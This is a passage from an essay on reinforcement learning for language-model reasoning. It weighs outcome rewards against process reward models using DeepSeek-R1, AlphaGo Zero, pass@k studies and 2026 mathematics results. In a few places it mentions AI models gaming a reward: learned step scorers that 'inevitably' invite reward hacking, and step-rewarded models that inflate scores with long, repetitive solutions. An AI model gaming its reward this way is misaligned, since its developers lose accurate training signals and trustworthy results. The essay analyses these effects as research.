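DeepSeek had earlier tried PRMs while developing R1 and given them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefits did not justify the extra computation.

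Completions address the first objection fairly well, since a program can cut a text at any point, even mid-thought, and estimate the success rate there. But they require much more computation for long chains of thought. Cutting one attempt at 50 points and finishing it eight times from each would take 400 completions. For the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training, that would be about two billion completions, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. A PRM avoids most of this computation by learning from a sample, but then the third objection applies.

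DeepSeek had similar trouble with a tree search that was modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero and guided by a value model. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so the researchers limited how many the search could explore, but it then sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model good enough to keep improving the search.

These objections concern the methods' reliability and the resources they require, not the limits of human imagination. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports the preference for outcome rewards, but not the usual reason for it. DeepSeek also cautioned that its failures did not show that these methods can't work. Ten months after R1 appeared, *DeepSeekMath-V2* did rely on a learned judge, which its developers kept retraining as the model improved.

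### Using outcomes to restrain step scores

In 2026, several groups tried to keep the detail of step scores while giving outcomes priority when the two conflicted. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) first trained a model directly on combined PRM scores, without that priority. The scores rose, but the share of right answers stayed flat. The PRMs also did worse on harder problems. They gave low scores to many correct solutions in a difficult training set, so learned judges sometimes reject good work, as the claim says people do. The paper does not report whether those solutions were unusual or merely long.

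VeriGate uses the outcome reward whenever at least one attempt in a group succeeds. It uses the PRM only when every attempt fails, since the outcome reward would then give GRPO no training signal. Each step then gets credit for its own score and all later scores in the attempt, compared with the group's average. Raising every total by the same amount therefore changes nothing, which removes one easy way to cheat. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy rose by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. A possible weakness is that if step scores are never negative, a longer attempt collects a higher total even when its steps are no better.

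Under this rule, the PRM cannot penalize an unusual solution that reaches the right answer. But when every attempt at a problem fails, it can still steer the model away from an unfamiliar approach that was close to working.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses both signals throughout. Its method, PROGRS, subtracts the average process reward model (PRM) score of the wrong attempts from each wrong attempt's score, so that wrong attempts as a group gain nothing from sounding plausible. In one example, a model asked to maximise a fraction with four variables assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4 instead of about 0.81. The reasoning looked orderly, and the PRM scored it 0.736. The wrong attempts in the group averaged 0.643, so this one kept a bonus of only 0.093.

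Right attempts keep their full PRM score as a bonus on top of the outcome advantage. In a group with both right and wrong attempts, the outcome advantage is at least 2 higher for the right ones. PRM scores lie between 0 and 1, so a right attempt always ranks above a wrong one if the weight on the bonus is below 2. The PRM can still score conventional solutions higher than unusual ones among the right attempts, which matters most when every attempt in the group is right and the outcome no longer separates them.

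With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and eight attempts per question, PROGRS reached 74.9% on a 500-problem MATH test and 59.0% on problems from the 2023 AMC competitions. Outcome-only training with sixteen attempts per question reached 69.7% and 52.0%. However, the PRM had 7 billion parameters, so the policy may have benefited from what the larger model had learned. On AIME 2024, accuracy was the same with and without the subtraction, so the subtraction doesn't account for all the gains.

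Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, mixed the two rewards in fixed proportions. They trained a model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K, then tested its answers on 1,319 questions and its reasoning on 45 of them:

| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
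| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, although according to the abstract they led to more valid steps. The model trained on step rewards alone wrote long solutions that often repeated or contradicted themselves. Adding a small outcome reward lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points and nearly tripled the share of solutions with valid reasoning. With only 45 questions, the percentages are imprecise, but a difference between 10 and 27 valid solutions is unlikely to be due to chance.

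A program assigned the step rewards in this experiment, using a narrower standard than most human judges would. Palandye and colleagues counted a step as correct only if its result matched a calculation in the reference solution, so a valid solution that took a different approach would have received little reward. The rule still produced the most accurate model, probably because such a small model rarely finds a valid solution to a school word problem that differs from the reference.

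## Whether outcome rewards have produced solutions people did not foresee

The claim's third assumption is that an outcome reward leaves the steps free. This is almost true by definition, since the reward is not calculated from the steps. But a model with this freedom may still write only familiar solutions. To show that outcome rewards have produced something unforeseen, an example needs a solution that was new to people and good reason to think that the outcome reward led to it. The clearest examples come from Go.

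### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game on the fifth line from the edge, further in than players usually played at that stage. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about one time in 10,000.

That estimate came from a policy network trained to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players. A value network had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself to predict the winner from a given position. During play, a search looked ahead from the moves the policy network rated as likely, then concentrated on those with the best predicted results. The policy network rated move 37 as very unlikely, but the search chose it because its predicted results were good.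 The choice therefore owed much to learning from outcomes, although AlphaGo had started from human play.

The search also contributed. If a policy gives a move a 1 in 10,000 chance, the move will appear in about one in every 625 groups of 16 attempts, so GRPO would rarely have rewarded it.

People can also think of moves that are rarely played. In the fourth game, Lee won with a move to which AlphaGo had likewise assigned a probability of about one in 10,000.

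### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, learned without human games. It knew the rules and began by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals online.

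DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. This is good evidence that imitation can limit a program's strength. It is weaker evidence about process supervision, because no expert judged the program's own moves.

Its outcome reward led AlphaGo Zero to rediscover a lot of human Go knowledge and to find new moves. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, then dropped some of them for variations that people had not known. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that beginners learn early.

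AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi as well. In results DeepMind published in 2018, it played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won about 91% of its shogi games against the program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

These programs learned from outcomes differently from R1-Zero. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero's search simulated 1,600 continuations. Training then moved the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, and its predictions of the winner towards the actual result. The win or loss was the only outside feedback, but the search turned it into a separate target for every move. AlphaGo Zero shows how much a program can learn from outcomes alone, but it does not show that giving every step of an attempt the same credit would work as well.

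The search also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger during play. Its Elo rating, a measure of strength based on game results, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone, a gap at which the weaker player loses practically every game.

Go suited this approach unusually well. A program can apply its rules exactly, so a search can look many moves ahead without guessing what a move will do. Under the usual scoring, every game has a winner, and there is no gap between winning by the rules and playing well. Self-play takes few resources compared with testing a drug or a public policy. It also supplies an opponent of equal strength at every stage, so about half of all attempts succeed and the reward nearly always carries information. By contrast, a language model may fail all 16 of its attempts at a hard mathematics problem, in which case the rewards don't distinguish between them.

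### R1-Zero on problems people had solved

The closest published equivalent among language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with outcome rewards directly after pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was taken as its final answer. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The training took about 198 hours on 512 processors, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000.

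The outcome reward clearly caused most of that rise, but training also constrained the steps in two ways. GRPO penalized the model for moving away from the reference copy, though the penalty was small and DeepSeek replaced the copy with the latest version every 400 updates. Attempts also had a maximum length. When DeepSeek doubled it to 65,536 tokens, after about 8,200 updates, accuracy and length both jumped.

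It is harder to argue that R1-Zero found anything new. AIME is a school competition whose problems have known answers and solutions written by people. R1-Zero went from solving 16% of them to solving 78%, which makes it far more reliable, but it may have used only familiar methods. DeepSeek's examples of what the model learned are reflection, verification and trying another approach, all of which good mathematics teachers recommend.

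### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets an equation containing x⁴. It then interrupts its solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It goes back to the original equation and starts again by squaring both sides.

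That is the same first move as before. The equation is of degree four in x but only degree two in a, so the useful insight is to solve it for a with the quadratic formula. DeepSeek's printed passage ends before anything like this appears. The model had learned to stop and reconsider, but people had long been doing that.

The dispute is mainly about where the habit of reflection came from. DeepSeek had three experts choose words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between 4,000 and 7,000 updates, and became much more common after 8,000. *SRPO* (2025) reports that another model showed little sign of checking early in training but clear reflection and backtracking later, and attributes the change to reinforcement learning.

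A raw count of a word also rises when answers get longer, as R1-Zero's did. The sharp increase in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so some of it may be due to the higher limit.

Other researchers looked for the habit before any such training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, on 500 MATH questions. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in some of its answers. R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found occasional reflection in a much smaller pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In *Logic-RL* (2025), a model was reflecting and verifying by the tenth training step, and words such as "check" then slowly became more common, with no sudden jump.

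These findings are compatible with *SRPO*. If a model reflects in one answer out of 500, a researcher who reads a few dozen early answers will probably see no reflection, but a training run with millions of attempts will have thousands of reflective answers to reinforce.

The most thorough study, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. It examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below one use in 20,000 tokens. One model with 32 billion parameters went from 10.8% to 91.4%, although its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. It wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm"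 and "let me check", did not replace it.

The word "wait" usually came from training data. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released intermediate versions, it appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4 times after a second stage that included written-out reasoning from other models. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to a peak of 17 per 1,000.

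The reward changed how OLMo-3 used words of revision such as "wait", as well as how often. Kou and colleagues gave the model correct partial solutions and copies with one arithmetic error inserted, then recorded whether it wrote such a word within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote these words more readily in general, but their use also distinguished errors from correct steps better, which improved a behaviour the model already had. In another experiment, though, reinforcement learning removed "wait" from the output of a model that had learned to use it through fine-tuning, so outcome rewards do not always strengthen this behaviour.

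A model can check its work without writing "wait", so the study can't rule out that some runs developed checking from almost nothing. It does show that accuracy can rise a lot without that word, the best-known sign of checking.

DeepSeek tried to rule out one source of the habit of writing second thoughts by training Qwen2-Math-7B. That model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have copied the habit from a reasoning model's chain of thought. It could still have learned it from people, who often write second thoughts in forum posts and worked solutions. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the developer's own instruction-tuned version.

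I think the base-model studies are more convincing, because the outcome reward selected and improved something people had already written down, which is far from finding a step they could not have imagined. Making a rare habit common can still be very valuable. If a model checks its work in only one attempt out of a hundred, users will almost never benefit.

### What R1 and a language reward add

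A comparison in DeepSeek's paper bears on whether human preferences about reasoning limit a model's performance. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, which nobody had asked for and its reward did not discourage. To measure the effect of preventing this, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without an added reward for keeping to one language. The added reward kept the language consistent, while the mixing got worse during training without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the added reward, and programming scores were slightly lower.

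Rewarding a human preference about the form of the reasoning lowered performance slightly, as the claim predicts. But any second reward can draw a model away from the first, whether or not it blocks good ideas. A model that must reason in English can still use any mathematical method, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of a judge who rejects the method itself.

The other comparison is between R1-Zero and the finished R1, whose training began with examples that people had helped to prepare. R1 did better on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 77.9%) and much better on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench (65.9% against 50.0%). It did worse on the Chinese school olympiad CNMO 2024 (78.8% against 88.1%) and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.8%). If starting from such examples generally limited what a model could do, R1 should have scored lower on all four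 tests.

But the examples contained few human ideas. DeepSeek collected thousands of problems, had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, and kept readable ones with correct answers. Annotators reworded some of these in a more conversational style, a language model reworded others to match, and people checked the results. R1 thus started largely from an outcome-trained model's reasoning, written in a style people found pleasant to read. The comparison can't show that human methods are harmless, because DeepSeek added hardly any human methods.

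DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people currently know how to do. The nine-point loss on CNMO might reflect giving up some of that potential, but it might equally come from the hundreds of thousands of other examples in R1's later training, many of which had nothing to do with mathematics.

### Credit for the mathematics of 2026

Unlike R1-Zero, the discoveries of 2026 pass the test of novelty. Models disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, found a faster algorithm for 3SUM and proved the Riemann hypothesis, all after experts had tried for decades. It is difficult to establish what caused these discoveries.

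The most direct public statement about training comes from *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). He writes that OpenAI optimises the results of its models' reasoning and has tried to follow a rule of not supervising the reasoning itself. This comes close to putting the third assumption into practice. He says the boundary between what is and isn't supervised is blurring, because models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use, much of which OpenAI has to supervise. He also describes the early breakthrough in 2023 as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought, and reports that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

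His essay concerns OpenAI's reasoning models in general. OpenAI has said that the proof on the unit distance problem came from a general-purpose model, and that it had neither trained the model specifically for mathematics nor set it up to search through proof strategies. A special search procedure is therefore an unlikely explanation, but OpenAI's account leaves open which rewards the model had received.

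For proofs, it is unclear whether a reward counts as process or outcome supervision. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI credited advances in reinforcement learning and heavy use of computing at answer time, but gave no details. If a grader marks a proof down for one faulty step, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, that is process supervision of the proof, but the chain of thought behind it may still be entirely unsupervised. A developer could then truthfully say that it never supervises the reasoning, even though a grader with conventional standards decides which written proofs earn a reward.

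The amount of human guidance varied widely. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a written proof and a Lean version. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents in the work. Alpöge guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*. WFTV's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports more than 250,000 pages of output. In such cases a person may have chosen the decisive direction or stopped the model from pursuing a hopeless one.

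That explanation fits OpenAI's next release much less well. In October the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results. Nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. People chose the problems but did not steer the individual proofs. Luck still plays a role when a model tries so many problems, since a model that solves one hard problem in eleven looks more impressive when readers see only the successes.

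That leaves pretraining and reinforcement learning, whose contributions are the hardest to separate. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom credits the model that produced the unit distance proof with "superhuman levels of patience with familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery". His remark suggests what each kind of training may have contributed. The machinery had been standard in number theory for decades, so the model almost certainly met it in pretraining. The patience more plausibly came from outcome rewards. R1-Zero's attempts grew much longer during training because long attempts reached the right answer more often, and a model trained to make long attempts will keep working on an approach that an expert would soon abandon.

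If this is right, outcome rewards helped produce solutions that people had not foreseen, mostly by getting a model to work longer and more carefully with ideas people had written down. The evidence is circumstantial, and it is weaker still for the Claude results because the published accounts describe how mathematicians worked with the model but not how Anthropic rewarded it.

Developers could find out more without revealing much about their methods. They could give the pretrained model and the finished one the same open problem, with the same number of attempts and the same computing power per attempt, and have Lean or a panel of experts check the results. OpenAI has measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing at answer time, but has not published the same figures for a model before reinforcement learning. Because the disproof is now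 public, the test would need a problem that was still open when pretraining ended.

That comparison would measure what reinforcement learning adds. Part of the claim, though, is that people would have prevented the discovery by judging the steps. Testing this would require a third copy trained on human approval of each step. DeepMind's Go experiments did not include such a copy either. They compared learning from wins with imitating people, and no professionals approved or rejected a program's moves while it learned.

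## How the model's own attempts limit outcome rewards

Researchers have often compared a pretrained model with the same model after outcome training, though mostly with small models and on problems with known answers. These comparisons test the second half of the claim, that only the model's own ability limits outcome supervision. An outcome reward can strengthen only solutions the model already writes, so the practical limit is M, the set of solutions it samples often enough to learn from. That threshold depends partly on how many attempts the developer can run.

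### Groups in which every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed, because their rewards are equal. If the model solves a problem with chance p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The group is mixed, and therefore useful, with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Chance of success per attempt | Mixed groups, G = 16 | Mixed groups, G = 256 |
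| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 23% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.026% |

Problems of middling difficulty nearly always give mixed groups. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that even with groups of eight, at least 83.2% are mixed at any success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that when successes are rare, the number of attempts needed to see one grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the success rate. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts at a success rate of one in a thousand. At one in a million, it takes about 3 million, which is more than half the attempts in R1-Zero's training run.

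A training run on mixed data rarely stalls completely, because the easier problems still produce a signal even when the hard ones produce none. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the larger the share of problems on which every attempt failed, the worse the model performed (a correlation of −0.86). But a model that is weak for any reason fails more often, so the correlation doesn't show that the missing signal held these models back. The problem is especially likely to affect software agents, since one pass or fail may cover a long series of actions. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) calls exploration on hard tasks the central difficulty in training them.

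### How many successes a run needs

One success is seldom enough, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many are needed, using tiny language models in a puzzle world whose every rule the researchers controlled. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a locked chest, but a few chests have a changed lock and open only with a hammer. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers chose how often the pretraining games showed a switch from key to hammer, then trained the models with a form of GRPO that rewarded them for getting out of the room.

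Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, and 53 learned it for all nine. When the pretraining games contained the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training lowered the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. So a reward based only on the outcome can still train a model out of a good but unusual step, which is the harm that human judges would cause, according to the claim.

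The researchers could predict a run's chance of success from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. With about 10 such groups expected over the run, one run in ten learned the switch. About 35 gave even odds, and about 80 gave a nine in ten chance. When the researchers reran the seemingly hopeless case with four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, against a prediction of 15.1. The base models were no more able than before, so the earlier failures came from the small budget rather than the model. By the same measure, a switch ten times rarer still would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds.

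The number of successful groups, meaning those with at least one successful attempt, predicted whether a run would succeed better than the number of successful attempts did. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A second success in the same group adds little, so some successes are wasted in large groups. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 102,400 attempts would give about 1,000 successful groups of 4 but only about 370 of 256. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 shifted with model size and training settings, so it may be quite different for a large model.

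### What base models solve in hundreds of attempts

The best-known evidence about the limit comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They asked whether outcome training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is an ordinary test score. With k in the hundreds, pass@k gives a rough estimate of how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

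They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and visual problems. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. In one batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

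A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises the success rate on one to 90% but lowers it on the other to zero. Average pass@1 then rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues saw both changes within a single training run on competition problems:

| Updates | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
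| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model is still far more useful to most users, because the base model's 256 attempts help only someone who can pick out the right one.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers an explanation for the trade-off. In its mathematical model, problems share a fixed set of strategies, and training shifts probability towards those that succeed often. For example, one strategy might solve nine problems in ten and another only the tenth. If training cuts the language model's use of the second strategy from 10% of attempts to 1%, average success rises from 82% to 89%, but the chance of solving the tenth problem within 16 attempts drops from 81% to 15%. The mathematical model cannot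 show whether training ever creates a new strategy, because it assumes that the base model already has them all.

The outcome reward does not prevent this narrowing. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the reward depends on the total probability the model gives to correct solutions, not on how the model divides it among them. A model that always adds the numbers from 1 to 100 in order gets the same reward as one that sometimes pairs them. If a harder problem later requires pairing, only the second model is likely to try it.

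Yue and colleagues also found that a teacher can expand the range of problems a model can solve. A model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. They suggest that outcome training did not expand this range because a language model has far more possible actions than a Go program and needs its pretraining to find any reward at all. In their explanation, the same pretraining also keeps most of the model's attempts close to solutions it could already produce.

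### Lucky guesses

A model that makes a thousand attempts may reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and pass@k counts that as a success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is possible. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was right too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

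Even with the correction, the two models were close on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output judged the reasoning. The researchers had it check each solution several times and confirmed some verdicts by hand, but it may still give higher marks to reasoning written in the explicit style that outcome training encourages.

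Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses. They read the responses that reached the right answer on the hardest school problems each model could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Lucky guesses therefore explain part of the base models' lead on some mathematics tests, but probably not all.

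### Longer training, and problems the base model never solved

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. NVIDIA's Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) method used many more updates. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers suspected that earlier studies had used too few updates and too narrow a range of problems for real exploration. The developers reported new reasoning patterns, but also some loss in pass@k. The clearest gains were on puzzles the base model did poorly on.

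NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of updates, the gains from ProRL's longer training shrank, and the model sometimes got worse. ProRL's successor, BroRL, makes many more attempts at each problem instead. An update can lower the probability of correct solutions that did not appear in the group of attempts, and *BroRL* (2025) proves that this side effect weakens as the group grows. This is consistent with the puzzle experiment in which large groups did badly, because that experiment fixed the total number of attempts, while BroRL increases it.

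The strongest counterexample to the idea that training cannot take a model beyond what its base model can already solve comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote new puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots by their coloured tape. They also invented a programming language for the solutions, so that none could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training it with a reward for passing every test brought no improvement, as the formula for mixed groups predicts.

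Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The model improved for about 100 updates and then plateaued, with almost no program passing every test. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model succeeded in under 1% of attempts for about 450 updates. Its success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and it solved all the test puzzles. The model probably had some successes to learn from during those 450 updates. Each update used 768 attempts, so even at a success rate of 0.1%, about half of the updates would have contained a success.

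Partial credit of this kind is still outcome supervision, because it depends only on the finished program. A base model that fails 12,800 times may still have a success rate of one in 10,000, so the experiment can't prove that the solutions were absent at the start, only that they were too rare for ordinary training to find.

Even with partial credit, the model never passed every test in a harder family of puzzles. Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It later combined skills it had learned separately, succeeding 60 to 70% of the time on some combinations, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. Those solutions are the closest to the unforeseen ones we would expect from the claim.

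### The dispute in late 2026

Researchers still disagreed in late 2026 about whether outcome rewards teach a model new abilities, though much of the new evidence suggested that they make it more reliable at what it can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model solved only after training. The base model solved every one within 64 attempts, though longer training did modestly improve reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counted a gain as new knowledge only if the base model had completed eight attempts at the problem and got them all wrong. This test is fairly lenient, since a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts will fail eight in a row about two-thirds of the time. Even so, few gains passed it. Most came from finishing within the length limit or answering more reliably. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026)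 reports that trained models also gain less than base models from extra attempts on agent tasks.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested where in a solution the improvement from training arises. They let a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. These substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, which had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35% of the gain.

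A model can be capable of every step in a solution and still have almost no chance of writing the whole solution. Here, 4% of a typical response is about 250 tokens. Even if the base model would make each of those choices half the time, it would almost never make all 250 in one response. It may not need all of them, though, and other choices could work as well.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) bases its answer to the dispute on that difference. It examines whether a model can perform each skill separately and whether it ever samples a complete solution that combines them. Some small models in its experiments performed every skill reliably but learned nothing from outcome rewards, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined skills, the same kind of reward produced large gains. On this view, whether reinforcement learning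 adds ability depends on the state of the base model when training starts.

I find this persuasive, since it accounts for both the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured and the sudden success on the Manufactoria puzzles.

### Bringing more solutions within reach

Developers can extend M by starting with easier problems, though the choice of problems matters. Sun and colleagues tried training on two intermediate families of similar difficulty before the hard Manufactoria family. Practice at matching patterns of tape led to near-complete mastery of the hard puzzles, which also involve finding patterns, but practice at treating the colours as binary numbers did not.

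In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5. The new models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts. They also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved, so some of the change may be due to chance. Because the method included a teacher's solutions, the gain does not show what outcome rewards can do alone.

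The average for ordinary training also combines very different results from different models. On AIME 2024, this training raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B from 23.3% to 36.7% but lowered that of a Llama model from 53.3% to 36.7%.

A model can also start from a partly solved problem. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the opening of a reference solution and adjusts how much it reveals, because the model learns most from a group of attempts when about half succeed. This made many problems useful for training that had previously been too hard. However, the model does not choose the opening, so if a person wrote the reference solution, the model may get little practice at starting in a way that people would not.

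Exploration bonuses still leave the opening to the model, but they reward attempts that differ from the others, so even a group of failures can produce unequal rewards. However, most unusual text is nonsense, and a simple novelty bonus rewards nonsense and promising ideas alike. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, has the same weakness. Yue and colleagues found that their base model became less coherent and less accurate at temperatures above 1. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* proposes raising the temperature only for hard problems and lowering it for easy ones.

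Search allocates the attempts more selectively. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) samples attempts as a tree, so that several continuations can share one beginning. If a good beginning is rare but the rest is fairly easy, ten continuations from it are far more likely to succeed than ten fresh starts. But the search must first identify the good beginning. Go programs had a reliable value network for this, while DeepSeek struggled to train one for text.

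The simplest remedy is a better base model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt, and an 8-billion-parameter one solved 20%. Wen and colleagues note that DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero did not work well on a 32-billion-parameter model, and suggest that the model's initial reasoning was too poor.

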